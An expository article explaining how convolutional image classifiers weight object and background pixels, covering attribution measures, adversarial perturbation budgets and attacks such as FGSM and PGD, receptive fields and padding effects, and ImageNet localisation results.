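# Object pixels and background pixels in CNN image classification

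## What it means for a pixel to be important

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by applying layers of small filters at every position in it. A photograph labelled "dog" contains pixels of the dog and pixels of the background, such as a lawn or a sofa. Some pixels affect the label more than others, and researchers have long studied how this influence divides between the object and its background. The answer helps show whether a classifier has learned the object or only its usual surroundings. It also matters for security, because an attacker may be able to change only a few pixels, or many pixels only slightly. Researchers use "important" in several senses, and a pixel can be important in one sense but irrelevant in another.

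### From pixels to a label

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) includes a test photograph of a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which range from 0 to 255 in the common 8-bit format (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Zeiler and Fergus scaled their pictures down, subtracted the average training image and cut out squares of 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives 150,528 numbers for each square.

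The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network lays a filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. The filter then moves on by two pixels and the calculation repeats, until the sums form a map of where the pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets every negative sum to zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the map. After a step that evens out contrast, 96 maps of 55 by 55 values remain.

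Four more filter layers work in much the same way on the output of the layer below. The last leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, process these numbers further, and the network ends with one number for each class it knows. That number is the class score, or logit. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

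P(class c) = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

The network assigns the image the class with the highest score, here "Pomeranian". During training on 1.3 million labelled photographs, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the error. The training labels name the object but don't specify where it is in the picture.

Because of the softmax, the probability of "Pomeranian" can rise either because the Pomeranian score went up or because the scores of other classes went down. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores. Other researchers, including Zeiler and Fergus, report probabilities, so their results are not directly comparable with results based on scores.

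### Object boxes and outlines

Both networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs that paid workers checked against dictionary nouns. Most experiments use the subset from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label, so the tennis ball in the Pomeranian photograph counts as background, even though "tennis ball" is also one of the classes.

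For every validation and test image, and for about 40% of the training images, workers also drew a rectangle around each instance of the labelled object. Each box had to be as small as possible while including all visible parts. One worker drew the box, another checked it, and a third looked for instances still without a box. In the average class, the object takes up 35.8% of the image. ImageNet had no object outlines at the time, so this figure was presumably calculated from the boxes and overstates the objects' area.

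How much a bounding box overstates an object's area depends on the object's shape. A ball fills 79% of the tightest square around it, while a fishing rod held diagonally fills almost none of its box. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which scores attribution methods against ImageNet boxes, acknowledges that boxes can contain irrelevant areas, particularly when the object is not rectangular. Tracing the object's outline avoids this but takes a great deal of time, as *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) notes, and boxes became the usual standard.

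Outlines for ImageNet came later than boxes and cover fewer images. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) uses outlines for 4,276 validation images from 445 classes, and *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes ImageNet-S, which has outlines for validation images, test images and some training images. Scoring methods by outlines instead of boxes can change their ranking. In *Rethinking Localization Map* (2020), Zhang, Wei and colleagues drew outlines on the validation set and rescored five methods that locate objects with the help of a classifier. CutMix fell from third by boxes to last by outlines, while the class activation map, the oldest of the five, rose from last to third.

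### Three senses of importance

**Sensitivity** is the effect of a very small change. Simonyan and colleagues began with a model in which the class score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A CNN's score is a far more complicated function, but close to a given image x a weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. With three colour values per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest:

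sensitivity of pixel i = max over colours k of |∂S/∂xᵢₖ|

A single backward pass through the network computes how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. The result is an attribution map (or saliency map), an image that gives each pixel a number for its share in the decision. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot, but it does not measure what would happen if the pixel were missing.

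**Removal effect** answers that question. Let m be a mask with ones on the pixels to hide and zeros elsewhere, let r be a replacement image, such as plain grey, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. Then:

removal effect of m = S(x) − S((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ r)

Experimenters measure a pixel's importance by occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's output at each position. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

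The formula does not specify r, and no choice of r is neutral. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) found in *What made you do this?* that filling the gap with zeros disturbed predictions more than filling it with the average value. The shape of the hidden area also matters. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, warns that hiding an object along its exact outline can leave a recognisable silhouette. Hiding its whole bounding box removes the silhouette but may cover neighbouring objects.

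**Sufficiency** reverses the procedure: keep some pixels and hide all the others. A set of pixels K is sufficient if the model still reaches the same decision with K alone,

f(x_K) ≥ τ

where x_K is the image with everything outside K replaced, f is the model's confidence in the class (a probability or a score) and τ is a threshold chosen beforehand. The whole image passes this test trivially, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which fail as soon as they lose any part.

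There are too many possible sets of pixels to check them all. Carter and colleagues instead hide one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, until every pixel is hidden. They then restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence passes the threshold. For an image with p pixels, this takes on the order of p² runs of the model, or about 2.5 billion for a 224-by-224 image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the search practical for ImageNet by ranking pixels with gradients and hiding them in batches. The sets they find are sufficient, but smaller ones may exist.

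### A case in which the measures disagree

Suppose that two patches of an object, say the dog's face and its tail, supply evidence a and b for the class, and that the score is

S = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1 in the photograph at hand. Hiding a patch sets its value to 0. The evidence adds up to 2, but the score cannot rise above 1.

| Measure | Patch a | Patch b | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|
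| Gradient of the score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score when everything else is hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Measured by sensitivity, neither patch matters, because a small change to either leaves the total well above 1. Hiding one patch at a time gives the same result, because either patch alone is enough for the full score. But hiding both destroys the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used nearly the same example to argue that gradients and single occlusions both miss saturated evidence, meaning evidence that has already pushed the output as far as it will go. They propose comparing the image with a reference, here a = b = 0, and dividing the whole difference in score between the patches. That difference is 1 and the patches are interchangeable, so each gets one half.

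A patch's measured importance also depends on the image's values of a and b. When a = b = 0.4, the score is 0.8, both gradients rise to 1, and hiding either patch lowers the score by 0.4. If the rule were min(a, b), the class would need both patches. Each patch would then count as important under an occlusion test, because hiding it would take the score from 1 to 0, but not under a sufficiency test, because neither patch would be enough alone.

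Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test on Inception, an ImageNet CNN, that gradually brightened photographs from black to their normal intensity. For most images, the output for the top class levelled off at around a fifth of full intensity. The class scores that feed the softmax levelled off too, so the upper limit of 1 on probabilities is not the only cause. A low gradient on the dog's face is therefore weak evidence that the face does not matter.

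Attribution methods also disagree on how to split the credit. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes an experiment in which either of two image patches was enough to produce the same output. Extremal Perturbation tended to credit only one patch. Most other methods credited both, although some of them may have credited everything, relevant or not. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference image, and conclude that every method makes assumptions. Anyone claiming that "the object matters more" therefore needs to report the measure and the replacement value they used.

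### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x, computed so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Without a limit the task would be trivial, since the adversary could paste in a picture of something else. The limit is the perturbation budget, and it comes in three common forms:

- **L-infinity** caps the largest change to any single number in the image. Every pixel may change, but only slightly.
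- **L2** caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a measure of their total energy. The adversary can spread the energy thinly or spend it in one place.
- **L0** caps the number of pixels that change and lets each of them change as much as it likes.

These budgets permit very different attacks. A change of 4 levels out of 255 to every colour value of a 224-by-224 image is hard to see, and it has about the same L2 norm as turning twelve black pixels white.

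Attacks also depend on the adversary's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit images and see the model's outputs, or must prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's confidence in the correct label y shrinks. The attack computes the gradient of J with respect to the image and moves every value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

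x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign appears because of the L-infinity budget. If the loss behaves like a weighted sum near x, a change δ raises it by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at value i. No δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so the loss rises most when each δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ. The total gain is then ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|, which can be large even when ε is tiny because an image has thousands of values. A region's share of that total depends on its area as well as on the sensitivity of each pixel, so a large background can contribute as much as a small object. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known demonstration, in which a change too faint to notice switches the predicted label from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that, in practice, the program also clips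 the result to valid pixel values.

FGSM trades precision for speed; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was never meant to find the smallest successful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers usually credit to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

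xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here Π projects the image back into the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confine either attack to part of the image by multiplying the perturbation by a mask of ones and zeros. Such a mask can restrict the attack to only the object region or only the background.

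### Reliance and exploitability

The two-patch example shows why an attack is a poor substitute for a measure of importance. At a = b = 1 the gradient is zero, so neither FGSM, however large ε is, nor PGD started from the same image changes anything. Yet lowering both patches by 0.6 reduces the score to 0.8. An adversary can erase the class with an L0 budget of two patches but cannot lower the score with a budget of one.

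If we add a background patch c, a piece of bare wall with value 0, and a rival class whose score is 3c, the wall plays no part in the original decision. Hiding it changes nothing, the dog's score has no gradient there, and the dog's patches suffice without it. But the loss does have a gradient at c, because a higher rival score lowers the probability of the right label. The wall is the easiest place to attack, and c can be found immediately with FGSM. Raising c to 0.4 increases the rival's score to 1.2, which is higher than the dog's score of 1.

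Which pixels the model relies on in ordinary images is therefore a different question from which pixels are easiest to exploit, and the two need separate evidence. Removal effects and sufficient sets bear most directly on the first question, since the pixels left in view keep their original values. In the second, an adversary can add evidence that the photograph never contained, and the answer can change with the adversary's budget and access to the model as well as with the model itself.

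## Why a CNN gives pixels unequal weight

Several independent causes make a CNN respond more strongly to some pixels than to others. One is what the network has learned about the labelled object. The others are the arrangement of its layers, the contrast in the photograph and where photographers tend to place their subject. These three would favour the same pixels regardless of what those pixels showed. Objects in ImageNet usually sit near the middle of the image and often have more detail than their surroundings, so any of these causes can produce an attribution map with a bright patch over the object.

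### Open and closed paths

A pixel affects the class score only through paths of units, one unit in each layer, that lead from the pixel to the score. Each ReLU on a path passes on a small change at full size if its input is positive and blocks the change if its input is negative. Max pooling passes on only changes to the largest value in a neighbourhood. Simonyan and colleagues show that the gradient follows the same unblocked paths back to the pixels.

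In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the sums), the score is a sum over paths, as *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) sets out:

S(x) = sum over all paths of (pixel value at the start) × (product of the weights) × (product of the gates)

Every gate is 1 or 0, so one closed gate switches off the whole path. Each photograph therefore selects its own active subnetwork, in the words of *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021). The gradient at a pixel follows directly, and *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) states it in this form:

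∂S/∂xᵢ = sum of the weight products over all open paths that start at xᵢ

Suppose a pixel feeds three units through the weights 2, −1 and 1, and these units feed the score through the weights 3, 4 and −5. If the second unit is closed, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−5) = 1. If a change elsewhere in the photograph opens the second unit, the gradient becomes 1 − 4 = −3. The score is now three times as sensitive to the pixel, and in the opposite direction, although the pixel hasn't changed. As long as no gate switches, the score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels. Yan Luo and colleagues hypothesised in 2015 that CNNs come closest to this linear behaviour in regions that contain an object they recognise.

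Gating should produce an uneven map, but it would favour the object only if the gates closed more often over the background. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found little sign of this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random noise, which could not help predict the label. Test accuracy barely changed, yet the trained network still had nonzero gradients on the patch. They also outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off hidden activations over either the object or the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead much more. But they judged from the feature maps that the filters passed object and background features about equally often. They did not count these cases, so this observation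 is only suggestive.

Gates and strides also create differences between neighbouring pixels that are unrelated to the picture. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the pixels between them once. In two dimensions, a pixel therefore falls under one, two or four positions of the filter. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found the resulting checkerboard in ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) obtained a regular pattern of positive and negative gradients from a uniform image even when the filter positions did not overlap, because each pixel always meets the same weight of the filter. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces similar patterns in ResNet-50 to max pooling and finds them weaker with average pooling. Comparing whole regions is therefore safer than comparing single pixels.

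### Edges and smooth areas

The same gates give more weight to pixels near edges. For example, a row of eight pixels might have the brightness values 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8. At each pixel, a filter subtracts the left neighbour from the right neighbour and then subtracts 1. The score is the sum of the filter's outputs after a ReLU. Over the flat stretches the filter gives −1, so the gates are closed. At the fourth and fifth pixels it gives 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, so the gates are open. The gradient is −1 at the third and fourth pixels, +1 at the fifth and sixth, and 0 at the other four, so small changes to those four do not affect the score.

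In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) derived the gradient at each pixel for a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the ReLU is in the same state at every position, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern of active positions is different at an edge, so the gradient is too. The gradient in a uniform area can still be large, as it would be across a clear sky if the filter responded to plain brightness. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers.

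"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared attribution maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet CNN, with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers changed the plain gradient map, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, gave nearly the same picture. A plain gradient map therefore depends on what the network has learned, but a crisp outline of a dog in an attribution map is weak evidence that the network uses the dog to classify the image.

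Removal tests can favour texture as well. If an experimenter replaces a uniform patch with its own average colour, the image doesn't change, so the removal effect is zero however much the classifier relies on that patch. The same replacement destroys the detail in a patch of fur. Covering part of a blue sky with a grey square has the opposite problem, because it adds edges to the image.

Texture favours the object only when the object has more of it than its surroundings, as with a shaggy dog in front of a bare wall. If a sleek black dog is surrounded by gravel, texture favours the gravel. A smooth background can still have large gradients. Kim and colleagues found them on the uniform background of a photograph of a cigarette lighter, where small gradients on irrelevant features in the higher layers had grown through repeated multiplication on their way down to the pixels.

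### Class activation maps

The weights that turn features into a class score encode what the network has learned about that class. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the last filter layer feeds fully connected layers that mix all positions, so no simple formula divides the score between positions. Many later CNNs instead use global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that this kind of score can be split exactly into a map of contributions from each position.

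Let fₖ(u, v) be the value of feature map k at position (u, v), let N be the number of positions, and let wₖ be the weight of feature k for the class. Leaving out any bias term, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) · Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ fₖ(u, v)

Changing the order of the two sums gives

S = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ M(u, v), where M(u, v) = (1/N) · Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, v)

M is the class activation map (CAM). Each cell holds one position's contribution to the score, and the cells add up to exactly that score.

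Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. One responds to dog faces and the other to grass. Their weights are 3 and 0.5 for the class "dog", and −1 and 2 for the class "golf ball".

| Position | Dog-face feature | Grass feature | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "golf ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
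| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Feature average, or class score | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The top left cell supplies most of the dog score, and the grass adds a little. For "golf ball", the grass contributes the most, and the dog's face lowers the score. The contributions always add up to the class score, but the weights determine whether the largest ones lie on the object.

Training determines those weights. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, one training step on a photograph of class c raises the weight of feature k by

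α · (1 − P) · Fₖ

where α is the step size, P is the probability the network gave to class c, and Fₖ is the average of feature map k. A photograph of any other class lowers the same weight by α · P · Fₖ. Dog faces appear in most dog photographs and few others, so their weight for "dog" grows. Grass appears with many classes, and the increases and decreases largely cancel. Nothing in the rule refers to the object. Its features gain weight because they accompany the label more reliably than most backgrounds do, and a sufficiently reliable background gains weight in the same way. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, give the example of sea lions and water.

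If a CNN weights pixels by learned evidence, the important pixels should be on whatever distinguishes the class, which may be only part of the object. In Zhou and colleagues' maps, the bright area for a briard (a French sheepdog) or a hen was the head, and for a barbell it was the plates. How the network pools its features should also matter. If it averages them, every additional part of the dog that activates a feature raises the score, whereas if it takes the maximum, only the strongest position counts. Zhou and colleagues trained both versions of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet CNN. The two classified about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% and 35.6%, but the averaging version was better at locating the object.

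Each cell in the map covers many pixels. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the later layers to obtain maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 256 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The original GoogLeNet has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which makes it look smooth without adding detail. Birchfield describes the same limit for Grad-CAM, a related method that replaces the class weights with averaged gradients and discards negative totals. Grad-CAM also works for networks without global average pooling, but its cells do not add up to the score. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside the block it covers.

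### Receptive fields and image borders

The pixels that can influence a unit at all make up its receptive field. Each additional layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the field by two pixels, but pixels near its edge have few paths to the unit. Along a single row, three layers of three-wide filters give seven pixels the following numbers of paths:

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

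Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed why the counts approach a bell curve. At every layer, a path moves left, moves right or stays where it is. Its total displacement is a sum of many such steps, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent steps is roughly Gaussian. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the process as diffusion. For n layers of filters k pixels wide with equal weights, the standard deviation is

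σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 20 layers of three-wide filters, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the starting positions of paths along a row have a standard deviation (σ) of only about 3.7 pixels. About 95% of these paths start within seven or eight pixels of the middle. The receptive field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the part with real influence, the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of that number.

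The proof assumes that every layer has the same positive weights. Luo and colleagues showed that the variance of the gradient follows the same curve when the weights are random, and they extended this to ReLU networks by assuming that the gates are independent of the weights. Trained networks satisfy none of these conditions exactly. In a network trained to label every part of street scenes, the effective field grew during training from a diameter of about 100 pixels to almost 150, still far below the theoretical receptive field's width of 505 pixels.

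Each cell in the last layer has its own bell curve. Global average pooling adds all the cells together, and their overlapping curves add up to a nearly level surface, so the middle of the photograph gets about the same weight as other areas away from the borders. Alsallakh and colleagues checked this by setting every weight to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel to the sum of the last filter layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, the count was constant over a large central area and fell only towards the edges.

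The fall in weight towards the image border comes from padding. A filter centred on a border pixel needs values from outside the image, and most networks supply zeros. With 3-by-3 filters and one row of zeros on each side, an interior pixel enters nine calculations, an edge pixel six and a corner pixel four. Without padding, the corner pixel enters only one. These differences multiply from layer to layer, and the affected band is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50. At the standard input size of 224 pixels, ResNets apply padding only at the top and left when they shrink the feature maps, so pixels at the bottom and right enter fewer calculations. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on 225-pixel images, which avoids this problem, and its accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%.

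The consequences can be severe for small objects. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when it lay in a band affected by padding, but a high score when they shifted the scene up or down. They expect less harm in ImageNet classification because the objects there are mostly away from the edges.

Borders also give a network a way to learn position. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed small ImageNet pictures at the top left or bottom right of a black image and trained networks to classify the corner. ResNet-18 still succeeded when they added a 128-pixel black border on every side. Every pixel in a 224-by-224 image is within 112 pixels of the border, so such a network could in principle weight evidence by position anywhere in the image, though whether it learns to do so depends on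 the training data.

### Object position and size in ImageNet

Fatima and colleagues measured how central and how large the objects are in each ImageNet class, using the human-drawn boxes. For a single object, their two scores are

centredness = 1 − max(|horizontal offset|, |vertical offset|)

size = area of the box / area of the image

where the offsets run from the centre of the image to the centre of the box. They average each score over the objects and images of a class. Most classes turned out to be highly centred, with an average size of about 0.5. Russakovsky and colleagues' figure of 35.8% also came from ImageNet annotations, and the reason for the gap is unclear. "Toyshop" had the highest value on both scores, "volleyball" was the least centred class and "balance beam" had the smallest objects. Object centres clustered around the middle of the image and almost never lay in a corner.

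Preprocessing strengthens this pattern. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which scales the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224-by-224 square. Even for a square photograph, this discards the outer 23% of the area, and those pixels have no influence on the label.

Taesiri and colleagues found only a small centre bias in ImageNet. They divided each image into a 3-by-3 grid, zoomed in and out around the middle of each cell, and recorded whether ResNet-50 recognised the object at any zoom level. The central cell had the highest recognition rate, but it was only about one to five percentage points above the worst cell. In ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, the gap was about 25 percentage points.

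Both findings may be true because of the size of the objects. A centred box that has the same proportions as the image and covers half its area spans the middle 71% of the image's width and height, which is enough to contain all nine points in Taesiri and colleagues' grid. An object can therefore be well centred and still provide evidence at every point.

A small, off-centre object is unusual for a classifier trained on such photographs, and its background takes up more of the image. Fatima and colleagues tested whether the background matters more in these cases. They erased the objects, used a program to fill the gaps with plausible surroundings, and gave the edited images to ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent CNN. It tended to correctly guess the missing object's class more often in classes with small, off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, which Fatima and colleagues attribute partly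 to some classes being harder to recognise than others.

### Separating the object from its position

Comparing two classes in the same photograph partly separates these causes. The texture, padding and object position are identical for both classes, so any difference between their class activation maps must come from the class weights. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. What the network has learned about each class can therefore change which parts of an image matter most. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining importance comes from position or texture.

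Moving the object is a more direct test of position. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of validation images along their boxes, shrank them and pasted them into the centre or the top right corner of a 224-by-224 background. The background was either the object's own photograph with the gap filled in or a randomly chosen one. On the original images, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.2% and ConvNeXt-Base 85.9%. On the altered images their accuracy, in per cent, was:

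| Object size | Background | ResNet-50, centre | ResNet-50, corner | ConvNeXt-Base, centre | ConvNeXt-Base, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | Own | 72.4 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 76.5 |
| 112 × 112 | Random | 55.9 | 55.6 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| 56 × 56 | Own | 45.8 | 36.7 | 59.6 | 50.1 |
| 56 × 56 | Random | 11.8 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

Object size affected accuracy far more than position did. On random backgrounds, shrinking a central object from 112 to 56 pixels reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 44 points, and moving the small object to the corner reduced it by another five. Global average pooling is one explanation. ResNet-50's final feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, of which the larger object covers about twelve and the smaller one about three. If the features respond equally strongly, the smaller object contributes a quarter as much to the score. However, shrinking the object also removes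 detail and exposes more background, so the test cannot isolate the effect of area. The corner test is also not very demanding for the larger object, which still reaches the middle of the image if it sits flush with the corner.

The choice of background made the problem worse. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects from ten classes, most of them dog breeds, onto backgrounds from classes such as "volleyball" and "gondola". ConvNeXt-Base often recognised these background classes even with the object erased. In the combined images, ResNet-50 identified none of the small objects in the corner and only 28.6% of the large ones.

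Much of the position effect seems to come from the training data rather than from the layers. When Fatima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background, its accuracy on small objects against random backgrounds rose to 54.6% in the centre and 54.5% in the corner. The same architecture can therefore be trained to classify these objects almost equally well in either position. Part of the gain may come from the visible borders of the pasted rectangles, which a network could learn to look for. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) raised another ResNet-50's accuracy on small central objects against random backgrounds only from 8.7% to 13.2%, and lowered it in the corner from 7.0% to 4.5%.

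Vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of using stacks of small filters, had similar difficulties. A model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, then fine-tuned on ImageNet, recognised only 5.6% of small objects in the corner of a random background. It recognised 46.4% of the larger objects in the centre and 47.9% in the corner.

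## The case that object pixels dominate the decision

A CNN trained only on ImageNet's labels, without the objects' positions, can produce attribution maps that locate the object. This suggests that most of the network's evidence comes from the object's pixels. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (2018) draws this conclusion from earlier localisation results. Most of the experiments date from 2013 to 2017 and used older CNNs, but researchers measured ResNets and vision transformers in a similar way in 2025.

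### Covering parts of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus designed their grey-square test to find out whether a network recognises the object or only its surroundings. Besides the Pomeranian, they tested a photograph of a car and one of a dog and several faces. In the car photograph, covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label most, although the strongest feature map in the last filter layer responded to text on the car. In the other photograph, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct label depended on the dog. A region can therefore activate the network strongly and still matter little for a particular class.

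All three results support the case for object pixels, but Zeiler and Fergus did not average the effect over a test set or compare it with bounding boxes. One of the same network's feature maps also responded to grass behind the objects, so the network had learned at least some background features. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out a general weakness of visualisation research, where the people who developed a method usually interpret its results by eye.

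### Finding objects without location labels

The ImageNet localisation contest provides a larger test. For each photograph, a program gives up to five labels with a box for each. An answer is correct if the label is right and the box overlaps the human-drawn one enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it must be at least 0.5.

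Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to locate objects in the 2013 contest. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest sensitivity as a sample of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background's. A colour segmentation program then used these samples to divide the whole image into object and background. They added this step because the gradient might highlight only the most distinctive part of the object. Finally, they drew a box around the largest connected piece of object. The method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for the group's entry from the previous year, which had learned from location labels but did not use a CNN.

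Zhou and colleagues used class activation maps instead. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They later reduced the error further by choosing a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. Their comparison on the contest's test images includes AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012, and OverFeat, another early CNN:

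| Method | Location labels in training | Top-5 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | No | 46.4 |
| CAM on GoogLeNet | No | 42.9 |
| CAM on GoogLeNet, with selected boxes | No | 37.1 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2 |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9 |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7 |

CAM on GoogLeNet had an error within three percentage points of AlexNet's, but GoogLeNet is a better network than AlexNet. GoogLeNet trained with location labels had an error more than ten points lower than CAM on GoogLeNet.

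These errors also include photographs that the network misclassified. With one guess per photograph on the validation set, Zhou and colleagues' modified GoogLeNet gave the correct label for 65.0% of photographs and both the correct label and an acceptable box for 43.6%. It therefore located the object in about 67% of the photographs it classified correctly. The figure for gradient maps on the original GoogLeNet is about 57%.

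Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, obtained similar results without gradients or class activation maps (CAM). Their method starts at the predicted label and works backwards through the network. In a fully connected layer, it keeps every input that raised the chosen output. In a filter layer, it finds the feature map that contributed most to each chosen unit and moves to a position in that map. In a max pooling layer, it moves to the largest value. The result is a set of points in the photograph. Mopuri and colleagues discarded isolated points and drew a box around the rest. The table gives localisation errors in per cent for one guess per photograph. CAM required modified versions of AlexNet and VGG-16.

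| Network | Gradient | CAM | Grad-CAM | CNN Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.2 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| VGG-16 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 55.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 61.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.5 | 55.4 | 75.3 | 56.7 |

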